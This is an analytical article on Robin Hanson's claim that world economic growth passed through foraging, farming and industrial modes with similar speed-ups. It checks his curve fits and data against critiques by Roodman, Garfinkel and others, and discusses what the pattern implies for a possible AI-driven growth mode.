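# Doubling-time ratios and transition lengths in past economic growth, and the forecast drawn from them

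## What is the claimed pattern in past economic growth?

Since 1998 the economist Robin Hanson has argued that the human economy has grown in three long eras of foraging, farming and industry. He holds that output grew at a roughly steady rate within each era, that each new era's rate was many times the previous one, and that the change from one rate to the next was quick. Another such change would cut the world economy's doubling time from about two decades to weeks or months. Hanson thinks the most likely cause is artificial intelligence that can do most human work.

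### Doubling times and world product

A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage in every period, so it always takes the same time to double. If an economy produces 100 units a year and grows at 3% a year, its annual output reaches 103 units after one year, about 134 after ten, 200 after a little over 23, and 400 after about another 23. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the continuous growth rate, which here gives 0.693 / 0.03, or about 23 years. Doubling times suit long history better than percentages because they make slow growth easier to picture. An economy growing at 0.08% a year, for example, takes about nine centuries to double.

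The claimed pattern concerns world product, the total output of the world economy. For modern times, statisticians calculate it by adding up each country's gross domestic product, the value the country adds each year by producing goods and services, after correcting for inflation and differences in living costs. The long-run series in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) starts in 1 CE. Foragers and early farmers kept no accounts, so economists use population as a proxy for their output.

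That substitution rests on an idea associated with Thomas Malthus. In a society that lives near subsistence, a better plough or a new crop mostly feeds more children, and the population grows until income per head is back about where it was. Total output then rises and falls with the number of people. The economic historian Brad De Long built the series that Hanson relies on by multiplying population by estimated income per head. In his preferred estimates, from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long 1998), the population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 425 million in 1500, while income per head rose only from 93 to 138 dollars a year at 1990 prices. World product therefore doubled a little over seven times, and population growth accounts for all but about half a doubling. Population is no longer a good substitute for output in the industrial era, because between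 1500 and 2000 the population grew about 15-fold while income per head also grew about 12-fold, or 47-fold if one accepts De Long's rough allowance for goods that did not exist in 1800.

In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper, De Long infers from slow population growth that early incomes were very low. He argues that preindustrial people with plenty of food double their numbers about once a generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. The world's population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so food and other resources must have been scarce nearly everywhere. Skeletons also suggest scarcity, since adult men in the preindustrial past averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today. De Long admits that this amounts to making data up "out of thin air", and he warns that the population estimates could be wrong even though they mostly agree. Still,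 a moderate error would not change the pattern much. If early income per head is wrong by a factor of two, the count for an era shifts by one doubling. A more serious problem is the dissenting population estimate De Long mentions for around 5000 BC, which is eight times higher than the others, a difference of three doublings.

### The three eras

Hanson calls a long period of roughly constant exponential growth a growth mode. His rounded figures for the three human modes are below, mostly as he gave them in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). The yearly percentages are calculated from the doubling times.

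| Era | Began | Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings of the economy | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million years ago | about 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 9 | – |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | 0.08% | 7 | about 250 |
| Industry | a few hundred years ago | about 15 years | 4.7% | 10 by 2008 | about 60 |

The foraging doubling time can be checked from population estimates. About 10,000 protohumans two million years ago became about 4 million modern humans by the start of farming, a 400-fold increase. That is a little under nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years if growth was fairly steady, as Hanson also assumes. For the later eras, he fitted curves to De Long's series with the oldest population figures replaced. His rounding has varied a little over the years (a quarter of a million years for foragers, sometimes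 a thousand for farmers). The 15-year doubling time for industry fits the twentieth century better than the twenty-first. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that world product took from 2000 to 2019 to double.

Fire, writing, cities, printing, steam engines, electricity and computers all changed how people lived, but on Hanson's account none of them by itself changed the growth rate of the whole economy. They were part of the growth within a mode. His explanation, in Hanson (2000), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, is that a fast-growing activity almost always slows down once the size of the surrounding economy limits it. Very rarely, one keeps its pace and remakes the economy around it, and total growth speeds up to match. Early farming would be an example, a small sector in a foraging world that grew at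 its own rate for millennia before it was large enough to show in the total. Hanson suggests that the faster mode did not start earlier because it needed a minimum scale. Farming may have needed foragers to be dense enough, and industry may have needed enough farmers.

Hanson sometimes extends the sequence backwards. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last half billion years, which would make the arrival of humans another speed-up of the same order. But brain size is a different quantity from economic output, and he concedes that the comparison becomes more speculative the further back it goes. The human economy itself has had two transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

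One can also read the same history as continuous acceleration rather than a series of steps. On Roodman's graph of world product, with both axes logarithmic, a single smoothly accelerating curve fits well enough that the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as "gentle undulations". Such curves reach infinity at a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about forecasting AI, allows in *A note on historical economic growth* that the record could reflect either continuous acceleration or a new mode. The choice matters because one can compare speed-ups and transitions only if there were separate modes.

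### Three claims

Hanson's pattern consists of three claims, and they can be true or false separately.

**The speed-up factors were large and similar.** A speed-up factor is the old mode's doubling time divided by the new one's. With the rounded figures, it is about 250 for farming and about 60 for industry. They are only loosely similar, since one is four times the other, but both are far larger than any speed-up within an era. The gap between them also depends on how one measures present growth. Hanson's preferred curve implies that the industrial mode is still speeding up towards a doubling time of about six years, which raises its factor to about 150.

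**Each transition took less than one doubling time of the old mode.** Hanson defines a transition as the passage from near the old growth rate to near the new one. He estimates that the agricultural transition took a few millennia, compared with a forager doubling time of 230,000 years, and that the industrial transition took a few centuries, compared with a farming doubling time of 900 years. People sometimes retell this as the much weaker claim of "a few doublings", but Hanson says less than one, from the IEEE Spectrum article to the later blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. For an economy that doubles every 15 years, his claim implies a transition shorter than 15 years, while a few doublings would allow 30 or 45.

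**Each mode lasted a similar number of doublings.** The world economy doubled nine times under foraging, seven or seven and a half times under farming, and about ten times so far under industry, so each mode enlarged it by a factor of a few hundred. If modes last for equal numbers of doublings, the faster ones must last fewer years, which would explain why the great turning points of human history get closer together towards the present.

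The forecast uses the claimed speed-up factor to estimate how fast the next economy would grow, the transition length to estimate how abruptly it would arrive, and the number of doublings to estimate when.

### A forecast with an "if" in it

Hanson says the economy would double every month if another transition came and resembled the past ones. He grants in the 2000 paper that another may not come, since the economy could be near some fundamental limit with no faster mode left to find. The calculation mainly divides fifteen years by 250, which gives about three weeks, or by 60, which gives about three months. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. In *Testing My Growth Model*, another of his blog posts, Hanson puts the change within about a century and has the economy take no more than five years to reach a mode in which it doubles every month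 or faster.

In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly" suggests a new mode with a doubling time of days. But in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay for general readers that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, he called the prediction "remarkably precise". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the consistency rests on two or three past cases.

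### From 1998 to *The Age of Em*

Hanson was interested in machine minds before he studied the pattern. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists a 1994 essay on "uploads", human minds copied into computers, in which he expected fast and cheap copying to cause a sharp transition. In June 1998 he published an essay on what explosive economic growth would require. Based on the supply of and demand for investment capital, he estimated that the switch to fast growth was roughly a century and a half away, unless some very broadly applicable technology brought it forward.

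That same month Hanson announced the historical argument in a text of a few lines, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998). He was then a health policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, where De Long had just produced his million-year series. *Long-Run Growth Trends* describes growth as a sequence of exponential modes and suggests that a faster mode might come within the next 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

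The first version of the paper followed in September 1998, and Hanson, by then at George Mason University, revised it several times during 2000. Edward Deevey had already plotted human population as a series of waves for toolmaking, agriculture and industry in 1960, and Joel Cohen had considered a sum of exponentials in 1995 but rejected it without a formal test. Hanson fitted the curves and then asked what the next one would look like. Roodman, in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, credits him as the first to study economic output, not just population, over so long a period.

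The claim that very fast growth might come next has stayed the same for nearly thirty years, but the forecast doubling time has varied by a factor of a hundred or more between versions and curves. By May 2000 Hanson's preferred curve gave a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, although a simpler curve in the same paper gave anything from under three weeks to four years. The essay that Finney reposted gives seven to sixteen days, and the 2008 article gives "a week to a month". *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's book about a society of emulated human brains, gives a few weeks or months and uses the pattern as background to a detailed picture of what the next era might contain.

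Finney noticed a tension between the claim that uploads could quickly bring very fast growth and an earlier essay by Hanson. That essay had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer, and that no single invention was likely to have such an effect. The reposted essay at least partly answers this. Hanson argues there that space colonies or new energy sources would not suffice, because people spend only a small share of their budgets on things like land and energy. About 70% of world income goes to human labour, so a cheap substitute for it would affect almost everything at once.

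### Why people who study AI take an interest

That answer is the main link to AI. Hanson estimates in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can double the stock of machines in weeks or months. But nobody can produce trained adults that fast, and machines are of limited use without workers. If machines could do nearly all the work, their makers could expand the workforce as fast as they expand any other product. The historical pattern does not depend on this mechanism, and Hanson presents the two as separate arguments that arrive at similar speeds.

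The pattern also offers a way to think about the pace of change without first settling how AI will work. Forecasters call this an outside view, meaning that they judge a case by the record of similar past cases rather than by its particular mechanism. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disagreed about this approach in 2008, in a long series of blog posts on how suddenly advanced AI would take off. Yudkowsky expected a machine that improves itself to gain power very quickly, and he doubted that economic output was the right thing to count. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he agrees that farming was a turning point, but for a different reason, which is that settled life led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. He thought a hundred times as many people probably did not produce a hundred times as much accumulated thinking. Output does have the practical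 merit of being a common measure. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues that cleverer people and cleverer machines both matter through what they get done, so one can measure either by the growth rate of the world economy.

More recently, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), where Roodman wrote his paper, has studied the same history in its work on AI. Its report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* draws a weaker conclusion than Hanson does. It argues that because growth has sped up greatly over history and no explanation for this is fully trusted, forecasters should give some probability to its doing so again.

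## How were the doubling times estimated?

Hanson estimated the doubling times by fitting smooth curves to 54 estimates of world product, which run from two million years ago to the year 2000. He tried two kinds of curve, which give similar doubling times for foraging and farming but differ for the industrial economy, where one gives 15 years and the other 6.3. Unless another version is named, the figures below come from the web version that Hanson revised on 3 May 2000. His abstract of December 2000 still describes the same two curves.

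### The data

Most of the 54 points come from De Long's series. De Long started from estimates of income per head by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which went back only to 1820, so he inferred earlier incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population growth was one percentage point a year faster for each extra $1,165 of world income per head. De Long assumed that the same relation held in earlier periods and used it to calculate incomes. His figures for world product before 1820 are therefore calculated from population alone, and some of their rises and falls come from the method. For example, the series shows world product falling by 14% between 1200 and 1300, although the population was 360 million in both years.

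De Long also published a version in which income per head stays at $115 until 1500, but this hardly changes the long-run doubling time. Between 5000 BC and 1500, world product doubles about every 950 years in his preferred series and about every 1,010 years in the alternative. Growth varied within that span. In the preferred series, the doubling time is about 1,100 years from 5000 to 1000 BC, 650 years in the last millennium BC, 1,070 years in the first millennium AD and 680 years from 1000 to 1500. These figures vary by a factor of less than two and show no clear trend, so a constant rate describes growth in the farming era tolerably well.

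The largest judgement call for the industrial era is De Long's allowance for new goods. He reckoned that about three-quarters of present spending is on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of income per head since then by an extra factor of four. He admits that he did this "somewhat arbitrarily". Spread over two centuries, the allowance adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth since 1800 and nothing to earlier growth. World product doubled every 15 years between 1950 and 2000 with the allowance, and every 18 years without it. Hanson used the series with the allowance, while AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a later analysis of De Long's figures, used the series without it.

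Hanson changed only the oldest part of the data. De Long's three figures for dates before 10,000 BC came originally from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, which Hanson considered forty-year-old speculation. He replaced them with two newer figures. The first, a population of about 10,000 two million years ago, came from a genetic study that John Hawks and three colleagues published in 2000. The second was Kenneth Weiss's 1984 estimate of about half a million people at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson assigned to the midpoint, 750,000 BC.

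With 4 million people at 10,000 BC, these figures give a doubling time of about 221,000 years before 750,000 BC and about 247,000 years after it. Whether growth looks steady depends on the date chosen for the middle point. If the half million people lived in 1 million BC, the doubling times become 177,000 and 330,000 years, which means growth slowed down. If they lived in 500,000 BC, the times become 266,000 and 163,000 years, which means growth sped up. Hawks and his colleagues said only that they could not reject exponential growth, which is a weaker claim than having found it.

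The average over the whole forager era depends less on which figures are used. Deevey's figures would have given a doubling time of about 200,000 years between 1 million and 10,000 BC, so replacing them changed the result by less than a fifth. AI Impacts also found that its conclusions did not seem sensitive to the disputed prehistoric figures. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data for the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

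About sixteen of the 54 points fall between 1900 and 2000, while only two fall before 10,000 BC. Hanson's method weights every point equally, so the twentieth century strongly influences the shape of the curves.

### A sum of four exponentials

The simpler of the two curves adds up several terms, each of which grows at its own constant rate for ever:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + A₃·2^(t/T₃) + A₄·2^(t/T₄)

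Here W is world product at time t, each T is a doubling time, and each A sets a term's initial size. A faster-growing term can start tiny and still overtake the slower ones, and the total's growth rate then rises to that of the faster term.

Hanson chose the eight numbers to minimise the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the curve and the data. Using logarithms makes a 10% error count the same in 5000 BC as in 1990, when the economy was tens of thousands of times larger. The results follow, with the growth of animal brains added for comparison.

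| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the mode before, in doublings | Growth of world product, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | over 6.3 |

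The unnamed term, with a doubling time of 58 years, does not match any obvious era of history. Hanson concluded that it served only to smooth the transition from farming to industry, which took longer than a sum of two exponentials allows. He kept it because the curve fitted visibly worse with three terms. The familiar sequence of roughly 230,000, 900 and 15 years is this table without the 58-year row. Omitting that row merges two moderate jumps in the growth rate into one large one.

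Hanson reports an average error of 1.8%, but his curve often misses world product by 20% or more in the farming era. De Long's series is flat between 1 and 400 AD, while an economy that doubles every 860 years would grow by 38%. From 1100 to 1300 the series falls by 19%, while the curve rises by about 17%. Hanson noticed these misses and attributed them to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years that his curve does not include. Given their size, 1.8% cannot be the typical gap between the curve and world product itself. Hanson does not say how he took the average, but he presumably measured it on the logarithms or their squares.

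He also fitted a hyperbola, a continuously accelerating curve that von Foerster had used for population. Its average error was 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004. The smaller error of the sum of exponentials is evidence in its favour, but weaker evidence than it looks, because the sum has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three.

### The CES combination

To get rid of the 58-year term, Hanson replaced the plus sign with a more flexible way of combining two quantities. Economists call it a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function:

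C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The old mode supplies x and the new mode supplies y. The power a controls how abruptly the economy moves from the old mode to the new one. At a = 1 the formula is an ordinary sum. As a becomes very large, C approaches whichever of x and y is larger, so growth switches to the new rate at once. When a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. To join three modes, one first combines hunting with farming, then adds industry to the result by the same formula, using a separate power each time.

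| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the mode before, in doublings | Growth of world product, in doublings | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 | – |
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

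This curve also has eight adjustable numbers: three doubling times, three starting levels and two powers. Its average error is 1.7%, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller than that of the four-term sum. The two fit almost equally well, but Hanson preferred this curve, mainly because every row now corresponds to a recognisable era.

The last row looks wrong at first sight, since the world economy has never doubled every 6.3 years. The explanation lies in how the formula mixes growth rates. If the old mode grows at rate g₁ and the new mode at rate g₂, then differentiating the logarithm of C gives

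growth of C = (1 − w)·g₁ + w·g₂, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

Total growth is a weighted average of the two rates, and the weight w on the new rate rises from zero to one as y overtakes x. (Hanson describes the case a = 0 as a product of x and y, in which the two growth rates add. As a approaches zero, however, the formula as written makes the economy grow at the average of the two.) A farming economy that doubles every 909 years grows at 0.08% a year, and an industrial one that doubles every 6.3 years grows at 11%. With a power of only 0.094, the weight on the 11% rises very slowly. Calculated from Hanson's parameters, it was 0.09 in 1800, 0.23 in 1900 and 0.45 in 2000, which gives total growth of 1.1%, 2.5% and 5.0% a year. In 2020 the two terms are equal, so the weight is one half and growth should be about 5.5%.

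The economy was doubling roughly every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and it would double every 6.3 years once the industrial transition was complete. The curve does not come near that speed for another two centuries. The 11% growth rate is extrapolated from the upward bend in growth since about 1750 rather than observed. The extrapolation is weak because, while growth is still climbing, a high final rate with a late midpoint produces nearly the same curve as a lower final rate with an earlier midpoint.

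Hanson interpreted the two powers in economic terms. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so one substituted for the other and the change was sharp. Farming and industry helped each other, since better farming released workers for factories and factories supplied farms with better tools, so the change was gradual. But he also saw a difficulty, because if the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020, much of the economy that has nothing to do with farming must still count as old.

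In the industrial transition, x and y are not the output of two sectors that one could find in national accounts. With a power of 0.094, total output at the midpoint is about 1,600 times as large as either term, whereas at the farming midpoint it was only a third larger than either term. In 1900 the industrial term was about two millionths of the farming term, although factories and railways already accounted for a good part of output in Europe and North America.

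Hanson looked for the new mode in science instead. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. The number of American engineers had doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. On this view, modern growth comes from networks of specialists who exchange knowledge, and those networks were growing at the new speed long before they were large enough to affect total world product. He called the coincidence of timing and speed only weak evidence. He also found that broader measures of science grow faster than narrower ones, so one can choose a measure that gives a doubling time of 15 years or one closer to six.

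### Predicting the twentieth century from the data to 1900

A curve with eight adjustable numbers can follow past data closely and still predict badly. Hanson therefore refitted both curves using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for 2000 with De Long's figure.

| | Growth of world product, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|
| De Long's series | 37-fold |
| Sum of four exponentials | 35-fold |
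| CES combination | 22-fold |

The sum's forecast was only 5% off after a century, which is surprisingly accurate for so simple a model. Growth in De Long's series had already risen from 0.6% a year in 1750–1800 to 2.7% in 1875–1900, though, so the curve had an acceleration to fit. The CES curve did much worse, mainly because it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years against 6.3. Hanson concluded that estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of dates.

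I would put less weight on the 35-fold forecast than its accuracy seems to justify, because of how the test was set up.

Hanson knew the whole series when he chose four terms, so the shape of the curve was not independent of the century it was used to predict. The 37-fold figure also includes De Long's allowance for new goods. Without that allowance, world product grew 19-fold, but removing it would also lower growth before 1900 and so change the forecast. De Long's figure for 2000 was a projection, since he was writing in 1998.

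### Growth since 2000

The years since Hanson wrote are a cleaner test, because neither curve was fitted to them. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019 by Roodman's figures. Hanson's parameters imply that it should have grown by a factor of 2.7 on the CES curve and 2.4 on the sum of exponentials. The next table gives average yearly growth for this and earlier periods, as continuous rates calculated from De Long's series up to 2000 and from Roodman's doubling after that.

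| Period | World product | CES curve | Sum of exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| 1950–1970 | 5.4% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| 1970–2000 | 4.1% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.6% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

The last row slightly understates recent growth relative to both curves, because Hanson fitted them to data that included the allowance for new goods and the recent figures leave it out. Adding the same 0.7 points raises growth since 2000 to about 4.3%, which is close to the sum of exponentials but still well below the CES curve.

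The CES curve still fits poorly if the comparison is extended to 2026. It has world product quadrupling between 2000 and 2026, so output would have had to double again in the seven years after 2019. That would have required growth of about 10% a year, or more than 7% if one grants the allowance for new goods. The world economy grew much more slowly than either rate, in part of a period that began with the pandemic recession.

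The direction of change is a bigger problem than the size of the error. In both of Hanson's formulas the growth rate can only rise, because the faster term always gains on the slower one. In the sum of exponentials it has almost finished rising, so a few slow decades could be chance variation around a steady rate, but in the CES curve it should still be climbing noticeably. De Long's figures show growth peaking at 5.7% a year in the 1960s and falling to about 4% in the 1990s, so the slowdown was already in the data Hanson used. AI Impacts also finds that acceleration weakened during the twentieth century and reversed over the last fifty years of its data.

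Geography may well explain the low CES power, and could also be used to defend the late midpoint, but it does not explain a final rate of 11%. Industry spread from Britain to the rest of Europe, then to Japan and much later to China, so a world total mixes countries at different stages and will show a slow transition even if each country's own was quick. But if the final rate were 11%, the countries that industrialised first should be growing at something like that rate by now. In the United States, by Roodman's figures, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Together these figures imply that total growth in a leading economy has slowed to about 2.4% a year. Hanson's 15-year doubling time is therefore better supported than his other industrial figure, though it is still somewhat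 faster than recent growth.

### Roodman's objection

Hanson's method does not specify how large a gap between a curve and the data should count against the curve, and Roodman regards that as a general weakness of such work. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he points out that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if one can call the remaining differences error. To compare curves properly, one has to say what the errors should look like if the curve is right. He names Hanson's paper among the many that do not do this systematically.

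The usual assumption is that errors are independent, so that one point lying above the curve doesn't make the next one any more likely to. If many neighbouring points miss on the same side, the curve probably has the wrong shape. Hanson's remark about fluctuations of 500 to 1,500 years describes this situation. De Long's dates between 1 and 1500 AD are mostly a century or less apart, so a single fluctuation covers many of them, and the 54 points carry much less information than 54 independent points would. Hanson gives no margins of error for his doubling times or CES powers, and margins calculated on the usual assumption would be too narrow.

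Roodman also objects that least squares ignores how shocks accumulate. An epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years changes everything that follows, but least squares attaches a separate error to each observation, as though one shock did not affect later growth. Roodman makes this criticism of Michael Kremer's 1993 study of population, which at least predicts each observation from the one before. The criticism applies more strongly to Hanson's curves, which depend only on the date. As a result, this method probably underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes.

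Roodman's own model includes random shocks to growth at every moment, so its estimates have margins of error. He estimates that a 1% larger economy has a 0.55% higher growth rate (in relative terms, not percentage points), with a standard error of 0.05 on the 0.55. He also notes that Hanson's formula, taken literally, implies that every later growth mode was already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. A term that doubles every 15 years and became dominant in 1903 would have started at a fraction of one person with some 40,000 zeros after the decimal point. Hanson's suggestion that a mode needs a minimum scale before it can begin avoids this problem, but the curves he fitted include no such threshold.

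In Hanson's favour, a forecast can be tested on later data without a theory of errors, and the sum of exponentials passed one such test and came close in another. The steps in the record also remain under Roodman's more careful statistics. When Roodman fitted his smooth model to the data from 10,000 BC to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as that of 1820, and he accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He also doubts how much the mathematics can add when the data are this bad.

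## How similar were the jumps in growth rate?

On Hanson's figures, farming sped up economic growth by a factor of about 250, and industry sped it up again by a factor of about 60 or about 145, depending on which of his doubling times for industry one uses. The two jumps differ by a factor of less than two on his preferred curve, but by a factor of four to six with growth rates that the world economy has actually sustained. Both comparisons assume that foraging, farming and industry each had a typical growth rate, which some people who have studied the same data doubt.

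### The factors from each set of doubling times

Each factor below is one mode's doubling time divided by the next mode's.

| Source of the doubling times | Foraging to farming | Farming to industry | Larger factor divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES combination (2000) | 246 | 144 | 1.7 |
| Hanson's rounded figures (2008) | about 250 | 60 | about 4 |
| Sum of four exponentials (2000) | 267 | 15, then 4 (57 together) | 4.7, with the last two jumps merged |

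Hanson reports these factors as the number of times the doubling time halved, which makes them look closer together. On the CES curve, the doubling time halved 7.9 times with farming and 7.2 times with industry. Those counts are within 10% of each other, but each halving is a factor of two, so a difference of 0.7 halvings makes the factor for farming 1.7 times the factor for industry.

Taken at face value, the terms in the sum of exponentials give little support for the idea that the jumps were similar. The three jumps in the human economy are by factors of 267, 15 and 4, so the largest is nearly 70 times the smallest. Hanson sensibly merges the last two because the 58-year term between them matches no known era, but this is a judgement about history that he adds to the fit.

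The close agreement on the CES curve depends on its extrapolated industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which is the least reliable number in the set. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson writes that each mode grew "a hundred times faster than its predecessor". This describes the ratios of 246 and 144 fairly well, but fits 250 and 60 less well.

### How much the inputs matter

If the two factors are multiplied together, the farming doubling time cancels out. What remains is the foraging doubling time divided by the industrial one, or 230,000 / 15, which is about 15,000. The farming figure only determines how that total divides between the two jumps:

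first factor / second factor = (foraging time × industrial time) / (farming time)²

If the farming economy had taken twice as long to double, the first factor would be half as large and the second twice as large, so their ratio would change fourfold. The jumps would be equal, at about 124 each, if the farming economy had doubled about every 1,860 years. The next table starts from Hanson's rounded figures and changes one input at a time.

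| Changed input | Foraging to farming | Farming to industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 250 | 60 |
| Industry doubles every 20 years | about 250 | 45 |
| Industry doubles every 23 years | about 250 | 39 |
| Farming doubles every 500 years | 460 | 33 |
| Farming doubles every 2,000 years | 115 | 133 |
| Farming growth averaged from 10,000 BC | about 145 | about 105 |
| Foraging began 200,000 years ago, with 10,000 people | 24 | 60 |
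| Foraging began 200,000 years ago, with 500,000 people | 70 | 60 |
| 100,000 people two million years ago, not 10,000 | 415 | 60 |

The best-supported change is to industry's doubling time. World product took 19 years to double after 2000, and an economy growing at 3% a year takes 23. A factor of 40 to 45 therefore fits the present world economy's growth better than 60.

The evidence for the farming era is much weaker. Hanson says De Long took his population figures back to 10,000 BC from the source Michael Kremer used in 1993. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also looked at radiocarbon studies, which roughly estimate a region's past population from the number of dated remains found there. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the essay,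 thought these studies were consistent with an average doubling time of about 2,000 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1. If that were right for the whole farming era, the two factors would be almost equal.

The starting date matters nearly as much. Hanson's doubling time of 900 years fits De Long's series from about 5000 BC, when farmers were already becoming the larger part of the world economy. The series hardly grows in the 5,000 years before that. If the farming era starts at 10,000 BC, world product doubled only a little over seven times in 11,500 years, or about once every 1,600 years. Hanson would count most of those slow millennia as part of the transition, which is reasonable, but his two factors then depend on when he starts the farming era.

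Hanson's foraging era covers two million years, most of them before our species existed. If the relevant growth began only about 200,000 years ago, again from 10,000 people, the same 400-fold increase took a tenth of the time. The doubling time would be about 22,000 years and the first factor about 24. However, Hanson's own data put the population at half a million in 750,000 BC. Starting from that number 200,000 years ago gives a factor of 70.

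Hanson's starting population of 10,000 may be too low, and a larger one would instead raise the first factor. His figure comes from genetic evidence, and one commenter on Garfinkel's essay points out that geneticists usually estimate an "effective" population, a measure of genetic diversity that for humans is far smaller than the number of people alive. Effective population can even fall while the real population rises, for example when a group with better technology wipes out its neighbours and much of their genetic diversity. Garfinkel had hoped that growth in effective population would roughly track real growth, but he replied that the commenter was most likely right. If 100,000 people were alive two million years ago, the population doubled fewer times, each doubling took longer, and the first factor rises to about 415.

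It is also doubtful that foragers had a steady growth rate. Garfinkel expects that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the rises and falls in their population. If the population was flat for long stretches and grew in bursts, the doubling time of 230,000 years is only an average, and the factor of 250 compares this average with a rate that farmers sustained for several thousand years.

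The first factor could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 400, and the second from about 30 to 150. Some changes make the jumps smaller but more alike. For instance, a foraging era of 200,000 years and present-day growth give factors of 24 and 39, which are closer together than Hanson's 250 and 60. A forecast from the pattern depends on the size of the jumps as well as their similarity, and the size is less certain.

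### Animal brains as a third case

Two factors are very few, so Hanson adds a third from the growth of animal brains. In his 2000 paper he takes two trends since the Cambrian explosion, about 550 million years ago, from a 1983 article by Dale Russell. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years. Brain volume relative to body size, which means brain volume divided by body volume to the power of two-thirds, doubled about every 50 million years. Absolute brain size combines the two trends:

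1/50 + (2/3) × 1/70 = 0.0295 doublings per million years

That is one doubling every 34 million years, or about 16 doublings. Dividing 34 million years by the foraging doubling time gives a speed-up factor of 148 with the sum of exponentials and 152 with the CES curve. Using the CES figures, Hanson gets factors of 152, 246 and 144 for the three jumps.

Hanson includes brains because, he argues, a human economy could not begin until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. On this view, brain growth was the process that mattered most before human population growth took over. But he says the figure "isn't directly comparable" because brain growth is not obviously growth in world product.

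That caveat is damaging because the speed-up depends on how brain volume converts into economic output, which nobody knows. When a quantity doubles every 34 million years, its square doubles every 17 million and its square root every 68 million. If an animal's useful abilities grew with the square of its brain volume, the speed-up would be about 75, and if they grew with the square root, it would be about 300. World product is measured in the same units before and after the farming transition, so the choice of units cannot affect that ratio. Hanson could also have used Russell's figures for relative brain size, which give a speed-up of 217, or for body mass, which give 304.

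The brain figure also tracks a record, whereas world product is a sum over everyone alive. The record may not belong to a single species, because the largest animal need not have the largest brain for its size. The brain trend doesn't measure the total number of animals or their combined mass, either of which would be a closer counterpart to world product.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson suggests a still earlier era, in which the universe was what grew. He calls both early eras "very speculative", but counts them among the switches that raised the growth rate by a factor of 60 to 250. For the universe, that range would mean a doubling time of 2 to 8.5 billion years, so it could have doubled only a few times before animals appeared. The similarity between jumps should be judged on the jumps to farming and industry, since only those two compare growth in the same kind of thing.

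### Were there separate jumps at all?

Calculating a speed-up factor requires an era on each side of the jump. In the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano argues that growth accelerated gradually, and supports this by listing how long each doubling of world product has taken since AD 0. He uses De Long's series without the allowance for new goods. The last column below shows how long the same doublings take in Hanson's sum of four exponentials, calculated from its published parameters.

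| Doubling ended in | Length in years | Previous length divided by this one | Length on Hanson's four-term curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | – | 870 |
| 1570 | 600 | 1.7 | 690 |
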